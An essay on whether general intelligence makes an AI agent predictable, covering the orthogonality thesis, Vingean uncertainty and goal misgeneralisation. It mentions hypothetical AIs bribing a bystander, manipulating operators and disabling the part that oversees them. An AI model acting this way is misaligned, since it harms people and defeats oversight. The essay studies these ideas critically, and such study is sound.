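# Does human-level general intelligence make an agent stable, reasonable and predictable?

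## The question, its terms and the two main answers

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine with general intelligence at about the human level or above. Philosophers, physicists and computer scientists disagree about how to build one and whether it would be dangerous. They also disagree about a more basic question, which is how much we could predict about its behaviour from its intelligence alone. Some writers expect it to be something like a person, with a mind of its own. Others think intelligence is a poor guide to what an agent wants, and that a machine as clever as a human could want nearly anything.

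*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI that equals or beats a well-educated adult in the range and depth of its mental skills. It scores ten equally weighted abilities, taken from a theory that psychologists built on a century of ability tests: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning on the spot, working memory, storing new memories, retrieving old ones, vision, hearing and speed. The standard is one educated person, not the combined expertise of all educated people, and it excludes physical skills. The question here is about an imagined machine that passes everything and so scores 100%. In 2025 GPT-5, the stronger of the two models scored in the paper, reached 57%, and stronger models have appeared since.

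*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects to this definition on the grounds that human cognition is not general in any meaningful way, and recommends measuring how fast a system adapts to new tasks. The objection applies more to the word "general" than to the idea of a machine with human-level abilities, since a machine could match an adult's abilities whatever they are called.

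If a system gets full marks on the tests of all ten abilities, what can we infer from that alone about how it will behave? We would know that it can plan, do algebra and work out what other people are thinking, but none of the ten abilities concerns what the system itself wants. The closest item tests whether a system remembers a user's rules and corrections and applies them later without a reminder, which measures its memory for the user's preferences, not its own preferences.

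### Two answers

One answer is that a machine with human-level general intelligence would be a person in all but body. Solving new problems takes new ideas, a mind that has new ideas can use them to revise its own aims, and nobody can predict an idea before someone has it. The physicist David Deutsch's 2019 essay *Beyond Reward and Punishment* argues along these lines that an AGI would set its own objectives and keep revising them. It would be thoughtful, open to argument and impossible to predict, much as people are.

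The other answer is that intelligence is a skill and does not determine an agent's goals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) argues in *The Superintelligent Will* that an agent could in principle have almost any final goal, however intelligent or unintelligent it is. He calls this the orthogonality thesis. One of his examples is a machine whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay. Someone who knows only that a machine is intelligent therefore can't tell what its goals are or how firmly it holds them. They could still predict its behaviour, but they would need other information, such as who built it and for what purpose.

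Some people argue more loosely that a clever machine would resemble a person. The website If Anyone Builds It, a companion to a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares about the dangers of AI, opposes this view. Its page *Curiosity Isn't Convergent* lists several of the arguments: a smart enough machine would surely be conscious, and so would feel for others in pain; it would love novelty, since nothing truly intelligent stays in a rut; and it would value beauty, since a sense of beauty is useful to humans. Another page, *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, also rejects an argument that would support the book's pessimism, that AIs would resent their unpaid labour and turn on humanity. It objects that this argument assumes humanlike emotions without arguing for them.

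Bostrom thinks such arguments come easily because people judge how different two minds are by the range they see among humans. The political philosopher Hannah Arendt and the television comedian Benny Hill seem about as different as two minds can be, he writes, but their brains would look nearly identical side by side. This is a fair warning about intuition, but it does not show that the first answer is false, because Deutsch's argument does not depend on familiarity. He thinks that anything able to create new explanations must do so in fundamentally the way that humans do.

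### The terms

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* defines an *agent* as "a being with the capacity to act". Philosophers usually tie action to intention, and many tie intention to beliefs and desires. Computer scientists use a broader definition, which includes anything that senses its surroundings and acts on them towards some goal. The broader definition is more useful here because it does not assume how much of a mind a machine has. In 1971 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt proposed that persons differ from other agents in that they reflect on their own motives and care which ones move them to act. A smoker, for example, may wish he did not want the next cigarette.

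*General intelligence* is the ability to solve problems and reach goals across many kinds of situation, including new ones. A woman who moves to a foreign city and within a month has found a flat, learned the bus routes and dealt with a burst pipe has a lot of it. A navigation app has almost none, even though it plans better routes than she can. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) drew a similar definition from the many that experts had offered. They define intelligence as a measure of how well an agent can achieve goals "in a wide range of environments". According to *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026), few definitions come closer to a consensus among researchers.

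In Legg and Hutter's scheme, an agent's goals come from outside. An experimenter cannot explain a task to a rat, so she steers it with food, and their formal measure uses rewards for machines in the same way. An agent earns its score by pursuing what the rewards favour and gets no credit for asking whether the goal is worth having. Deutsch would say that this leaves out the main thing. In a statement reported in The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, he says that human thinking is "primarily about choosing motivations". If "general intelligence" already includes choosing one's own ends, then the first answer is half true by definition. But that would settle very little, since an engineer could still build a machine that passes all of Hendrycks and colleagues' tests, and we would still need to find out whether it chooses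 its own ends, a question that a definition without that requirement leaves open.

*Instrumental rationality* is skill at finding effective means to whatever ends one has. In *Instrumental Rationality*, Way gives the example of someone who decides to give up smoking and so stops buying cigarettes and spends less time around smokers. Bostrom uses "intelligence" in roughly this sense, to mean skill at predicting, planning and fitting means to ends.

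*Responsiveness to reasons* is the ability to judge ends as well as means, and to change one's ends when there is good reason to. For example, a man who has spent twenty years trying to outdo his brother responds to a reason when he sees that the contest is not worth winning and gives it up. *Practical Reason* (Wallace and Kiesewetter, 2024) describes practical reason as the human capacity to settle by reflection what one is to do. Such reflection can include judging whether an end is worth pursuing.

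Judging whether an end is worthwhile looks like a mental task, so the imagined machine, which equals an adult at every mental task, can presumably do it. It could write a good essay on why counting sand is a waste of a life. But making that judgment is different from acting on it, and the two main answers differ on whether the machine would then stop counting.

A *final goal* is something an agent wants for its own sake. Someone who plays the piano alone in the evening, with no audience or exam to prepare for, wants the playing itself. An *instrumental goal* is something an agent wants because it helps to achieve another goal. Bostrom gives the example of filling out a tax return. Hardly anybody has a drive to do this, but most people do it because failing to would cause trouble that interferes with nearly everything else they want.

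The AI systems closest to the imagined machine are mostly *language models*. A language model is a neural network, which is a program with a very large number of adjustable numerical settings. Engineers first train it to predict the next piece of text in a huge number of documents, adjusting the settings after each error. They then train it further, with example answers and rewards for good results, to answer questions, reason through problems or carry out tasks.

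### Three adjectives with nine meanings

People who ask whether an intelligent machine would be predictable, reasonable and stable can mean quite different things by each word.

| Word | What it can mean | An everyday case |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable | One can foresee its single actions | A commuter takes the 8:10 train every weekday |
| Predictable | One can foresee the outcome | A good plumber will have the leak fixed by evening, by whatever method |
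| Predictable | One can tell what its goals are | A car salesman wants the sale, whatever he is about to say |
| Reasonable | It is good at finding means | A burglar picks the one house on the street with a broken alarm |
| Reasonable | Its preferences are consistent | A diner who prefers soup to salad and salad to pâté also prefers soup to pâté |
| Reasonable | It responds to reasons | A father stops wanting his daughter to be a doctor when he sees how she hates it |
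| Stable | It keeps its goals over time | A farmer wants at sixty what she wanted at twenty, to keep the land in the family |
| Stable | It keeps its character across situations | A nurse is as patient with her own children as she is on the ward |
| Stable | It does the same on repeated attempts | A baker's loaves come out alike every morning |

Of these nine properties, only skill at finding means follows fairly directly from general intelligence in the thinner sense, since an agent that reaches its goals in many environments has to be good at finding ways to reach them. Even so, Bostrom notes that an agent could be extremely intelligent without being fully instrumentally rational in every domain. The claim that general intelligence brings any of the other eight needs an argument or some evidence.

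The senses of "reasonable" are the easiest to confuse. *Instrumental Rationality* (2013), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, distinguishes them with the case of a madman who wants above all to start a nuclear war, knows that pressing a certain button will do it, and intends to press it. He has found an effective means to his end, and his desire, belief and intention are consistent. If reasons come from an agent's own strongest desires, he has reason to press the button. If they come from what is valuable independently of anyone's desires, then presumably he ought not to press it, but he could not discover this by checking his own attitudes for inconsistency. A philosopher who ties all reasons to desires thinks being reasonable involves little more than skill and consistency, and so will not expect greater intelligence to make the madman safer.

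An agent can also be consistent but mistaken. In another of the encyclopedia's cases, a woman wants a gin and tonic and mistakes a bottle of petrol for gin. Drinking what she mixes would be consistent with everything she believes, but she has no good reason to do it.

Strange preferences need not make an agent hard to predict either. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays. He would choose agony on a future Tuesday over slight pain on any other day. Bostrom, who retells the case, takes no stand on whether this is irrational, but argues that it need not be unintelligent, because the man could be an excellent planner. Anyone who knew about this preference could also predict many of his choices, such as booking dental work for Tuesdays.

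An agent can also be stable in one sense of the word and not in another. A politician can want high office for forty years while being charming in public and cruel at home, so his goal is stable but his manner depends on who he is with. A darts player can aim at the same spot with the same calm on every throw and still land the darts in different places.

Once the meanings are separated, the two answers conflict less than they seemed to. Deutsch expects a machine whose ideas and goals are unpredictable but which is still reasonable, in that it can criticise its own aims. Anyone who knew the design of Bostrom's sand-counter could predict its goal, and the machine would be stable for as long as it kept that goal, but most people would call the goal absurd. Both machines are good at finding ways to achieve their goals. The remaining dispute is about where goals come from and whether thinking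 harder tends to change them.

A system can be predictable without having general intelligence. A household thermostat turns the heating on when the room falls below 19 degrees and off when it gets warmer. It does the same thing every time, so anyone who can read the dial can tell what it will do, what temperature the room will reach and what its goal is, if it can be said to have one. But it has no general intelligence, and it will keep the heating on even if someone opens a window in January.

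An amateur watching a highly intelligent chess master at a tournament cannot predict her next move, but he knows what she is trying to do and would bet on her doing it. Writers on AI use the term Vingean uncertainty for being less sure of a more capable agent's moves but more sure of the result. Deutsch points out that an AGI could learn to win at chess and then choose not to, or abandon a winning line mid-game for a more interesting one. The master could do the same, and she may well lose on purpose to her six-year-old nephew. The amateur's confidence about her aim therefore comes from the tournament, with its prize money and rankings, and from what he knows about people who enter tournaments, rather than from her intelligence. If a machine of equal skill took her place, he would have to find out what it was trying to do.

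## Predicting an agent's actions and predicting their outcome

The amateur at the chess tournament cannot predict the master's next move but would bet on her to win. *Belief in Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2008) discusses two similar cases. In the first, Yudkowsky is visiting a distant city and a local friend drives him to the airport. He has no idea which way his friend will go at each junction, but he is confident before they set off that they will reach the airport. He would be just as confident if his friend lived across town and had to take completely different roads.

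Most predictions work differently. An astronomer who wants to know where Mars will be next year starts from where the planets are today and calculates forward step by step, so a mistake halfway through makes the answer wrong. Yudkowsky can predict that he and his friend will reach the airport without calculating each step of the drive or even knowing where in the city it starts. He relies on his friend wanting him to catch the flight, planning well enough to get him there, and knowing the city. If roadworks block one street, the friend will take another, so a wrong guess about the route doesn't affect the prediction that they will arrive.

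In the second case, Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, plays a lesser grandmaster whom Yudkowsky calls Mr. G. Yudkowsky doesn't play well enough to tell their skill levels apart. In any position, his best guess for either player's move is the move he himself thinks is best, so he would guess the same move for both. His belief that Kasparov is the better player doesn't change these guesses, but it does lead him to expect Kasparov to win. A draw or a win for Mr. G would count against the belief, and the more strongly Yudkowsky holds it, the more probability he puts on a win for Kasparov.

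A reader who commented on *Belief in Intelligence* found neither case remarkable and compared both to a thermostat. Its owner knows how warm the room will be but not when the heating will come on, which depends on the weather and how many people are in the room. The commenter seems right that in all three cases something adjusts its actions to suit the circumstances and so brings about the same result. Intelligence widens the range of obstacles an agent can overcome. A thermostat can cope with a cold night, while Yudkowsky's friend can cope with a flat tyre, a closed bridge and a passenger who has left his passport at the hotel.

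### The same odds on every move

An observer can be equally unsure about two players' moves and yet much surer of one player's result. For example, suppose a player has ten possible moves, one that wins the game and nine that lose it. The observer knows this but can't tell which move wins, so he gives each a 10% chance of being the winning move.

One player chooses among ten moves by rolling a ten-sided die, so the observer gives each move a 10% chance. The other player is a master who finds the winning move 99 times out of 100. The observer expects her to play the winning move, but as far as he knows, each of the ten is equally likely to be that move, so he again gives each a 10% chance.

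| The observer's estimate | Die-roller | Master |
|---|---|---|
| A particular move is the winning one and the player chooses it | 1% | 9.9% |
| A particular move is a losing one and the player chooses it | 9% | 0.1% |
| The player chooses that move (the sum of the two rows above) | 10% | 10% |
| The player wins (ten times the first row) | 10% | 99% |

The odds on the moves don't show how much a player's choice depends on which move is good. The die-roller picks without regard to quality, while the master almost always picks the good move, and the observer can know this about the master without knowing which move that is. The difference in their success grows with the length of the game. If a player had to find the only winning move three times in a row, the die-roller would succeed in one game in a thousand and the master in about 97% of games.

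The observer should also react differently to a surprising move depending on who plays it. A move that looks terrible probably is terrible if the die-roller plays it, but if the master plays it, the observer should suspect that he has misjudged the position, and he may well become more confident that she will win.

Another reader of Yudkowsky's essay objected that a pinball also ends up in the hole at the bottom of the machine by a path nobody can trace, and asked whether gravity was such a genius. One reply uses the difference in the table above. Someone who knew the chances of the ball going left or right at every bumper could calculate that it would reach the bottom, but they couldn't calculate that Kasparov would win from the observer's odds on each of his moves without also knowing that he was trying to win.

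### Vinge's principle

However long the observer studied the master, he could improve his odds only up to a limit, according to *Vinge's Principle*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on mathematics and AI. In any domain too complicated for perfect play, less intelligent agents cannot predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones. The principle is named after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who once tried to write a story about a superhuman mind. The editor John Campbell rejected it, telling Vinge that neither he nor anyone else could write such a story.

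Chess gives a simple argument for the principle. If a club player could always predict the next move of Deep Blue, the computer that beat Kasparov in 1997, she could play as well as Deep Blue by making whatever move she predicted it would make. She can't play that well, so she can't always predict its moves. The engineers who built Deep Blue wanted it to play better than they could, so they also had to give up the ability to always predict its moves, though they still knew that it would try to win.

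Club players can sometimes predict a chess master's moves, but not always. When the master has just lost a queen and can take her opponent's in return, any club player can see that she will. A club player might predict four out of five of the master's moves and still lose every game to her, because the moves he misses decide the game.

A reader of the Arbital entry asked whether someone could predict Deep Blue's moves by working through its program with pencil and paper. In principle they could, but it would take far too long to be useful, and the skill would be the program's rather than the person's. Anyone who runs a copy of the program can find out what it will do, but Arbital restricts the claim to prediction without the help of a machine.

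Vingean uncertainty means being surer of an agent's result but less sure of its moves. Anyone who builds a machine more capable than themselves therefore has to approve the design without knowing what the machine will do at each step, relying on what they know about its aims and how it chooses.

Surprising behaviour does not show that an agent is intelligent. The die-roller is as surprising as the master but has no skill. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* notes that a program can also surprise people by searching options that they rarely consider, even if it is less competent than they are overall.

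### Predicting from beliefs and goals

Yudkowsky predicts where the car will end up from what his friend wants and is able to do. The philosopher Daniel Dennett had described this method decades earlier. *Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) asks how someone playing against a chess computer might predict its moves. They could trace the electricity through its circuits (the physical stance), read its program and assume that it runs as designed (the design stance), or work out the most rational move for a player that wants to win (the intentional stance). The best chess computers of 1971 were already too complex for even their designers to predict using the physical or design stance, so the intentional stance was an opponent's best hope.

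In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) describes the method. The observer first decides to treat the thing as a rational agent, then works out what it ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, given its purpose or needs. The observer then predicts that it will do whatever best serves those wants if those beliefs are true. In one of Dennett's examples, a mouse can see a cat waiting at one mousehole and a piece of cheese at another. An observer can predict which way the mouse will go without knowing anything about its brain.

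The observer starts by assuming perfect rationality and then assumes less of it as he discovers mistakes. Dennett thinks this works on people nearly all the time, and also on fish, clams and thermostats. The method can therefore work on things that aren't clever, but only if they behave as if they were pursuing something.

The 1971 paper names three situations in which the method may fail to yield a good prediction:

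- The observer can't find out what the agent knows or wants.
- The agent's goals and information don't single out one best move.
- The observer is worse than the agent at working out the best move.

The last of these is close to Vinge's principle, and it applies more to predicting the move than to predicting the result. Dennett's mouse has a problem easy enough for the observer to solve, so the observer can predict its exact action. Kasparov's problem is too hard for most observers to solve, but they can still assume that he will solve it and predict that he will win.

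Exact prediction can also miss patterns in what an agent does. In *The intentional stance*, Dennett imagines Martians who know physics so well that they can predict the closing prices on Wall Street from the movements of particles, without supposing that anyone there believes or wants anything. They know every movement that a stockbroker's fingers will make. But Dennett thinks they would be missing a real pattern, because the broker could have placed the same order by telephone or in different words, with the same effect on the market. Yudkowsky's passenger relies on a pattern of this kind when he ignores the turns and predicts that he will arrive at the airport.

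The method is weakest when the observer has to decide what the agent ought to want. For people, Dennett starts with wants such as survival, food, comfort and freedom from pain. For creatures on another planet, he would rely on natural selection, which tends to produce animals suited to surviving and reproducing. A machine built by engineers needn't have any of those wants.

### A proof that smarter machines are unpredictable

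The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, presents the idea behind Vinge's principle as a proof. He wants to show that nobody can precisely and consistently predict the specific actions of a smarter-than-human system, even if they know its final goals. The steps are:

1. Suppose that a person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence, meaning a system smarter than any person.
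2. That person can then make the same decisions as the superintelligence.
3. So that person is as smart as the superintelligence.
4. By definition no person is as smart as that, so the supposition in step 1 is false.

Step 3 follows only if the person can predict all the machine's decisions. An ordinary adult can play noughts and crosses perfectly, so a superintelligence could do no better than draw against her. Whenever she has two crosses in a line, the third square is empty, and the machine has no winning move of its own, she knows where it will play. Being able to predict these moves doesn't make her its equal at physics. The proof therefore shows at most that nobody could predict everything the machine did, and people might still predict a great deal of it.

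Even this depends on the program having no options outside the game, because with such options the domain is no longer simple. Arbital gives the hypothetical example of a noughts-and-crosses program that gets onto the internet and offers a bystander twenty thousand dollars to punch its opponent.

Yampolskiy also assumes that predicting a decision takes the same ability as reaching it. A clerk who has worked for a brilliant judge for ten years may know that she nearly always rules against landlords who neglect their buildings. He could predict her next ruling on a leaking roof even if he couldn't write the ruling himself.

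Yampolskiy accepts that statistical forecasts can do better than chance, and that people can often foresee what a system will do overall without foreseeing the steps. But he concludes that unpredictability will forever make completely safe AI impossible, and this doesn't follow. If a chess program can output only legal moves, its owner may be surprised by nearly every move and still be certain that it will never move a rook diagonally. Putting comparable limits on a machine that acts in the open world may be very hard, but the proof gives no reason to think it impossible.

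A different argument starts from a result in the theory of computation that no single procedure can determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. Alfonseca and colleagues applied this to AI in 2021, as Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe in an essay for an Open Philanthropy contest on AI. The argument involves a machine that runs whatever program it receives and starts hurting people if that program stops. A procedure that could tell whether any given machine was safe would therefore have to tell whether any given program stops, which no procedure can do. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that the same reasoning would show that no general method can tell whether any given program will behave like a calculator. Engineers still build reliable calculators, because they only have to understand the particular program they are writing.

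### Being unpredictable on purpose

Sometimes an agent does best by making itself impossible to predict. In matching pennies, Ann and Ben each put down a coin at the same moment. If the coins show the same face, Ann pays Ben a dollar, and if they differ, Ben pays Ann a dollar. Suppose Ben knows that Ann chooses heads 70% of the time, so he plays heads in every round. He wins a dollar in 70% of rounds and loses one in 30%, so Ann loses 40 cents a round on average.

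If she chose heads 60% of the time she would lose 20 cents a round, and if she always chose heads she would lose the whole dollar. If she plays heads and tails equally often, in an unpredictable order, she loses nothing on average, whatever Ben does. If she alternated between them, Ben would soon notice and win every round. Her safest course is to toss the coin and play whatever comes up.

Game theorists call a rule that selects actions with fixed probabilities a *mixed strategy*. Tennis players have reason to vary the direction of their serves, and tax inspectors to vary which firms they visit, so that others cannot anticipate them. In such situations, an agent's skill at finding means to its ends makes its individual actions unpredictable.

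A stronger chess player might foresee most of the master's moves, but greater skill at Ann's game wouldn't help anyone guess how her coin will land. Her results over many rounds are easy to predict, though. If she plays 10,000 rounds with an even mix, there is about a 95% chance that her average result per round will be within two cents of zero. Ben can probably also predict her strategy if he knows that she understands the game and expects him to look for patterns.

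### Where outcome prediction fails

The prediction in the airport case depends on what the friend wants. If he secretly wants Yudkowsky to miss the flight and stay another night, his driving skill and knowledge of the city make a missed flight more likely. An observer who is wrong about a competent agent's goal will confidently predict the wrong outcome. In the example with ten moves, if the master had decided to lose, the observer's 99% estimate would be very bad, and worse than his estimate for the die-roller.

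An observer who knows an agent's goal may also still not know how the agent will pursue it. Yudkowsky can be sure of reaching the airport without being sure that the friend driving him will stop at red lights. Yampolskiy argues that an AI can bring about any desirable result in infinitely many ways, and that the great majority of these are undesirable and unsafe, mostly because of side effects. To rule those out, an observer would have to know what else the agent cares about, or what it cannot do.

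The agent must also be good enough at its task. Kasparov was skilled enough that people could confidently predict he would beat most grandmasters, but nobody could have been very confident of the result against a player of his own strength.

Some tasks can't be done reliably at any level of skill. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) compares noughts and crosses, chess and pinball. Nearly everyone can learn to play noughts and crosses perfectly, and the best computers play chess far better than any human. But once a pinball has to bounce more than a few times before it returns to the flippers, neither a person nor a superintelligence can plan the next shot. The ball's motion is chaotic, which means that tiny differences in where it starts grow until any forecast is useless. A more capable machine could react faster or aim for the less chaotic parts of the table, but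 it couldn't work out the ball's path. AI Impacts gives the weather more than ten days ahead as another example.

Chaos is a bigger problem for plans that an agent must fix in advance than for agents that can correct their course. AI Impacts rejects stories in which an AI says one sentence to its operator, changes his tone of voice in his next conversation, and so sets off a long chain of events that ends exactly as the AI intended. Something will happen along the way that no intelligence could have foreseen. But AI Impacts notes that people could partly control the weather, for instance by seeding clouds, if they adjusted their actions every day. Yudkowsky's friend corrects his course in the same way. City traffic may be as hard to forecast as the weather, but he only has to look at the road in front of him and choose the next turn.

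### Does intelligence make a system hard to predict?

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suspect that predicting intelligent machines involves a paradox. They argue that intelligence and the ability to predict are closely connected. As a system becomes more intelligent, it uses better methods of prediction, and so becomes harder for others to predict. A system that a much less intelligent one could easily predict arguably isn't very intelligent. They conclude that there is a trade-off between intelligence and predictability, and that intelligence may be what makes a system unpredictable.

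Greater ability makes even a single action more predictable when the observer can solve the problem too, but it can make the action less predictable when the problem is too hard for the observer, which is the case Vinge's principle covers. If someone asks a six-year-old to add 17 and 25, she might answer 42, or 32 if she forgets to carry the one, or 312 if she writes the two column sums side by side. An accountant will say 42, so an observer who can add will find his answer much easier to predict. When the observer knows the agent's goal and wants to predict the outcome rather than the action, greater ability makes the prediction easier whether or not the observer could solve the problem. For example, a passenger can be more confident of reaching the airport with a better driver.

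Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also give a more careful argument. Its first premise is that no intelligent system can predict with certainty how its own deliberation will turn out, because it can find out only by weighing the reasons. Its second premise is that if a reliable and fairly simple procedure could predict whether the system would do harm, a sufficiently intelligent system could apply it to itself and learn the result of its deliberation without deliberating. It follows that no such procedure exists.

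Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum acknowledge that their argument depends on the word "certainty". People often predict their own decisions with high confidence, such as not having ice cream for dinner, so the first premise is false of predictions that are merely very probable, and the argument doesn't rule them out. They reply that when the survival of humanity is at stake, a high probability isn't enough unless the predictor can prove how large the error might be. That standard is reasonable for safety, but it is far stricter than the one we use when we call a person or a bridge predictable.

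They add that even probable predictions may be impossible. They cite a 1970 theorem that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. They take this to mean that anything able to control an AI would have to be about as complex as the AI, and perhaps as dangerous. The airport case is a reason to doubt that prediction requires such a complex model. Yudkowsky's model of his friend consists of one goal and two facts about the friend's abilities, and it is enough to predict that they will reach the airport.

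Their strongest objection concerns the agent's goal. Suppose that engineers train a robot to find a red square in a maze, and it becomes very good at this. It may have learned to prefer red ground, while the engineers believe it has learned to solve mazes. If they then let it out into the world with a pot of red paint, it would start painting the ground. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that building a known goal into a machine would solve the problem of prediction, but they think nobody knows how to do this for the kinds of systems likely to become AGI. If they are right, we can't know the goal of such a system, and we need to know it to predict the outcome. But the difficulty would then come from how engineers train machines rather than from the machines' intelligence. A much less intelligent robot with the same training could surprise its makers in the same way, though it would probably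 get less done before they stopped it.

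## Whether an agent's goals can be predicted from its intelligence

To predict what a competent agent will bring about, an observer has to know what it wants. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis implies that the observer can't work this out from how intelligent the agent is.

Bostrom calls intelligence and final goals "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". According to his thesis, an agent could exist with nearly any combination of the two. By intelligence he means instrumental reasoning, which he argues an agent can use to pursue any goal, much as a navigation app can plan a route to a hospital or a casino.

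Bostrom claims only that "more or less any" level of intelligence could go with "more or less any" final goal, which allows for exceptions. A very unintelligent system may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal. A goal must also be connected to the agent's decision-making to count as the agent's goal, and that connection takes processing power. An agent that can rewrite itself and urgently wants to be stupid won't stay intelligent for long. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Bostrom's Oxford colleague Stuart Armstrong adds another exception, goals that would take five planets' worth of material to write down. He says the thesis is false if taken literally and defends a restricted version, in which highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal, provided that the goal is of manageable complexity and doesn't refer to the agent's own intelligence.

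The standard example in this debate is the paperclip maximiser, a machine whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* asks the reader to suppose that aliens offer us a fortune for every paperclip we make. We would have no special difficulty working out how to make a lot of them, and we would still remember to eat. A machine that wanted paperclips for their own sake would face the same planning problem.

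Arbital distinguishes two forms of the orthogonality thesis. The weak form is that an intelligent machine could pursue a pointless goal, such as making paperclips, and the strong form is that such a machine need not be twisted or defective. The strong form would be false if a machine could keep pursuing paperclips only by failing to notice that they are pointless. People who expect an intelligent machine to reason its way out of a silly goal therefore reject the strong form, but they can still accept the weak one.

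### If beliefs can motivate

One objection to the thesis is that a sufficiently intelligent machine would come to believe that some things are good and others bad, and that these beliefs would move it to act. The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume thought that beliefs alone can't do this, because action also requires a desire. A burglar and a nurse may both believe that an old woman lives alone, but the burglar breaks in and the nurse brings her soup because they want different things. If Hume was right, a machine could learn every fact and still not act until it wanted something.

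Not all philosophers accept Hume's view, and Bostrom describes three ways in which the thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong:

- Moral beliefs might motivate an agent, but it could have other desires strong enough to override them.
- An agent could be as intelligent as you like without ever forming the beliefs that motivate.
- Someone might build a system so alien that it has nothing like our beliefs and desires, but which still pursues whatever goal its builders choose.

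The reply that a stronger desire could override moral motivation concedes part of the objection. A machine that had moral beliefs but a much stronger desire for paperclips would still have some moral motivation, which would affect its behaviour whenever no paperclips were at stake. It might, for example, treat visitors courteously but take their car if it needed the steel.

It is hard to see how a machine could write a good essay on why counting sand is a waste of a life without coming to believe it. Bostrom would have to say that the machine can write the essay without holding the belief in a way that motivates it. An ordinary chess program, which is unlike a human mind, finds winning moves without much that resembles a wish to win, but nobody knows whether a design like that could reach human-level general intelligence.

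### Armstrong's arguments

Armstrong argues from how people might build intelligent agents rather than from moral philosophy. He starts with scientists, whose ethics have varied widely. Darwin was humanitarian, Newton was vindictive, and the mathematician Ted Kaczynski mailed bombs to people. These examples suggest that intelligence doesn't determine a person's morals, but they are all human.

His more general argument uses AIXI, a mathematical design for an ideal agent that pursues whatever reward it receives. No computer could run AIXI, but it shows that one method of reasoning can serve any goal that a reward can measure. He then imagines something like AIXI trying to design a machine that could exist in our world and would serve the same goal. Anyone who rejects the thesis has to claim that, for some goals, even this designer would fail, and so would a human society that was desperate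 to build such a machine and had a million years to do it.

For human-level machines, Armstrong points to how people behave at gunpoint. They will use all their intelligence to fill in forms, walk dogs or put sharks into tanks. An engineer could build both gunman and victim into one machine, with a simple part that measures progress towards some goal and punishes a clever part that does the work. Armstrong expects that a humanlike clever part would soon adopt the goal as its own, as some hostages do, although there is a risk that it would try to disable the simple part instead.

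For machines above the human level, he imagines an *oracle*, a superintelligence that accurately answers questions about what would happen if someone took a given action. Engineers could connect the oracle to a human-level machine with any goal. The machine would ask about each of its options and choose the one that best served its goal. Together, the two would be superintelligent in pursuit of that goal. So anyone who thinks superintelligent machines can have only certain goals must also think nobody could build an oracle.

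The oracle argument is good against someone who thinks predictive skill can be used for any goal, but it assumes that Deutsch, who disagrees, is wrong. He could reply that a mind good enough to be an oracle would choose its own problems and might decline to answer.

Armstrong admits that his arguments don't prove the thesis for machines that people could build, though he thinks they make it more likely. He defends a weaker claim about those machines, that high intelligence constrains an agent's goals very little.

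### What could exist and what is likely

The orthogonality thesis is a claim about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, so it can't be used to predict which goals an actual agent will have. For example, it implies that a highly intelligent paperclip maximiser could exist, but not how likely anyone is to build one.

It takes little to support a claim about what could exist. Arbital argues that if it takes a million bits to specify a mind, there are 2 to the power of 1,000,000 possible minds, so a claim that none of them has some property has that many chances to be false. But the same argument also supports the claim that brilliant machines devoted to nursing the sick could exist.

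The thesis still matters because, if it is true, it defeats the common argument that a very intelligent machine would be safe since it would recognize that a goal like making paperclips is pointless.

Bostrom goes beyond the thesis by adding that a machine with a simple goal, such as counting sand, would be easier to build than one with humanlike values. This is plausible if programmers write the goal by hand. It is less plausible for language models, which start by learning from human writing and have no line of code where an engineer could specify a goal.

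Some critics accept that strange combinations of intelligence and goals are possible in theory but dispute the conclusions drawn from this. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls the paperclip scenario highly unrealistic, because intelligence evolved to serve an organism's needs and what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. This is a good reason not to expect an animal to evolve the goal of maximising paperclips, but it applies to a machine only if the way engineers make the machine also ties its learning to its needs.

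*Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations* (2024) also distinguishes what could exist from what a selection process would produce. A species that strives for its own extinction is possible, but natural selection is unlikely to produce one. According to the paper, the goals that training does produce could still be dangerous. So people can accept this distinction without being optimistic, but they have to look at how the machine is made.

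### Predicting goals from the designers

Bostrom thinks that people can often predict an agent's goals, but not from its intelligence alone. One way is to find out what goal its designers want it to have and whether they have the skill to make it pursue that goal stably. This kind of prediction is possible even before the machine exists.

The programmer of a traditional chess program writes the rule that scores each position, and anyone can read it. Engineers don't write a language model's goals this way. They know what they rewarded in training but have to infer what the model now pursues.

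Yudkowsky and Soares think that an agent's goals can't be predicted from its intelligence. Chapter 4 of their 2025 book is called "You Don't Get What You Train For", and its online companion, *Resources for Chapter 4*, includes the question of why an AI trained to be helpful would end up wanting the wrong things. Many different goals can produce the same behaviour during training. In Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's example, a robot has to find a square in a maze, and the square is always red during training. A robot that likes red ground scores exactly as well as one that wants to solve mazes, so the scores can't show which goal the robot has. The two robots would behave differently if the square were blue.

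Natural selection is the usual comparison. It favoured ancestors who left more descendants, and a taste for sugar and fat helped them do so. People inherited that taste and now like ice cream, but they don't want descendants above everything else, and many want no children.

A wrong goal may be a disadvantage, but training can only remove it if it lowers the score during training, and the taste for red ground doesn't. This argument alone can't support the book's far stronger conclusion, quoted in *IABIED Book Review*, that if anyone builds a superintelligence using "anything remotely like current techniques", everyone on Earth will die.

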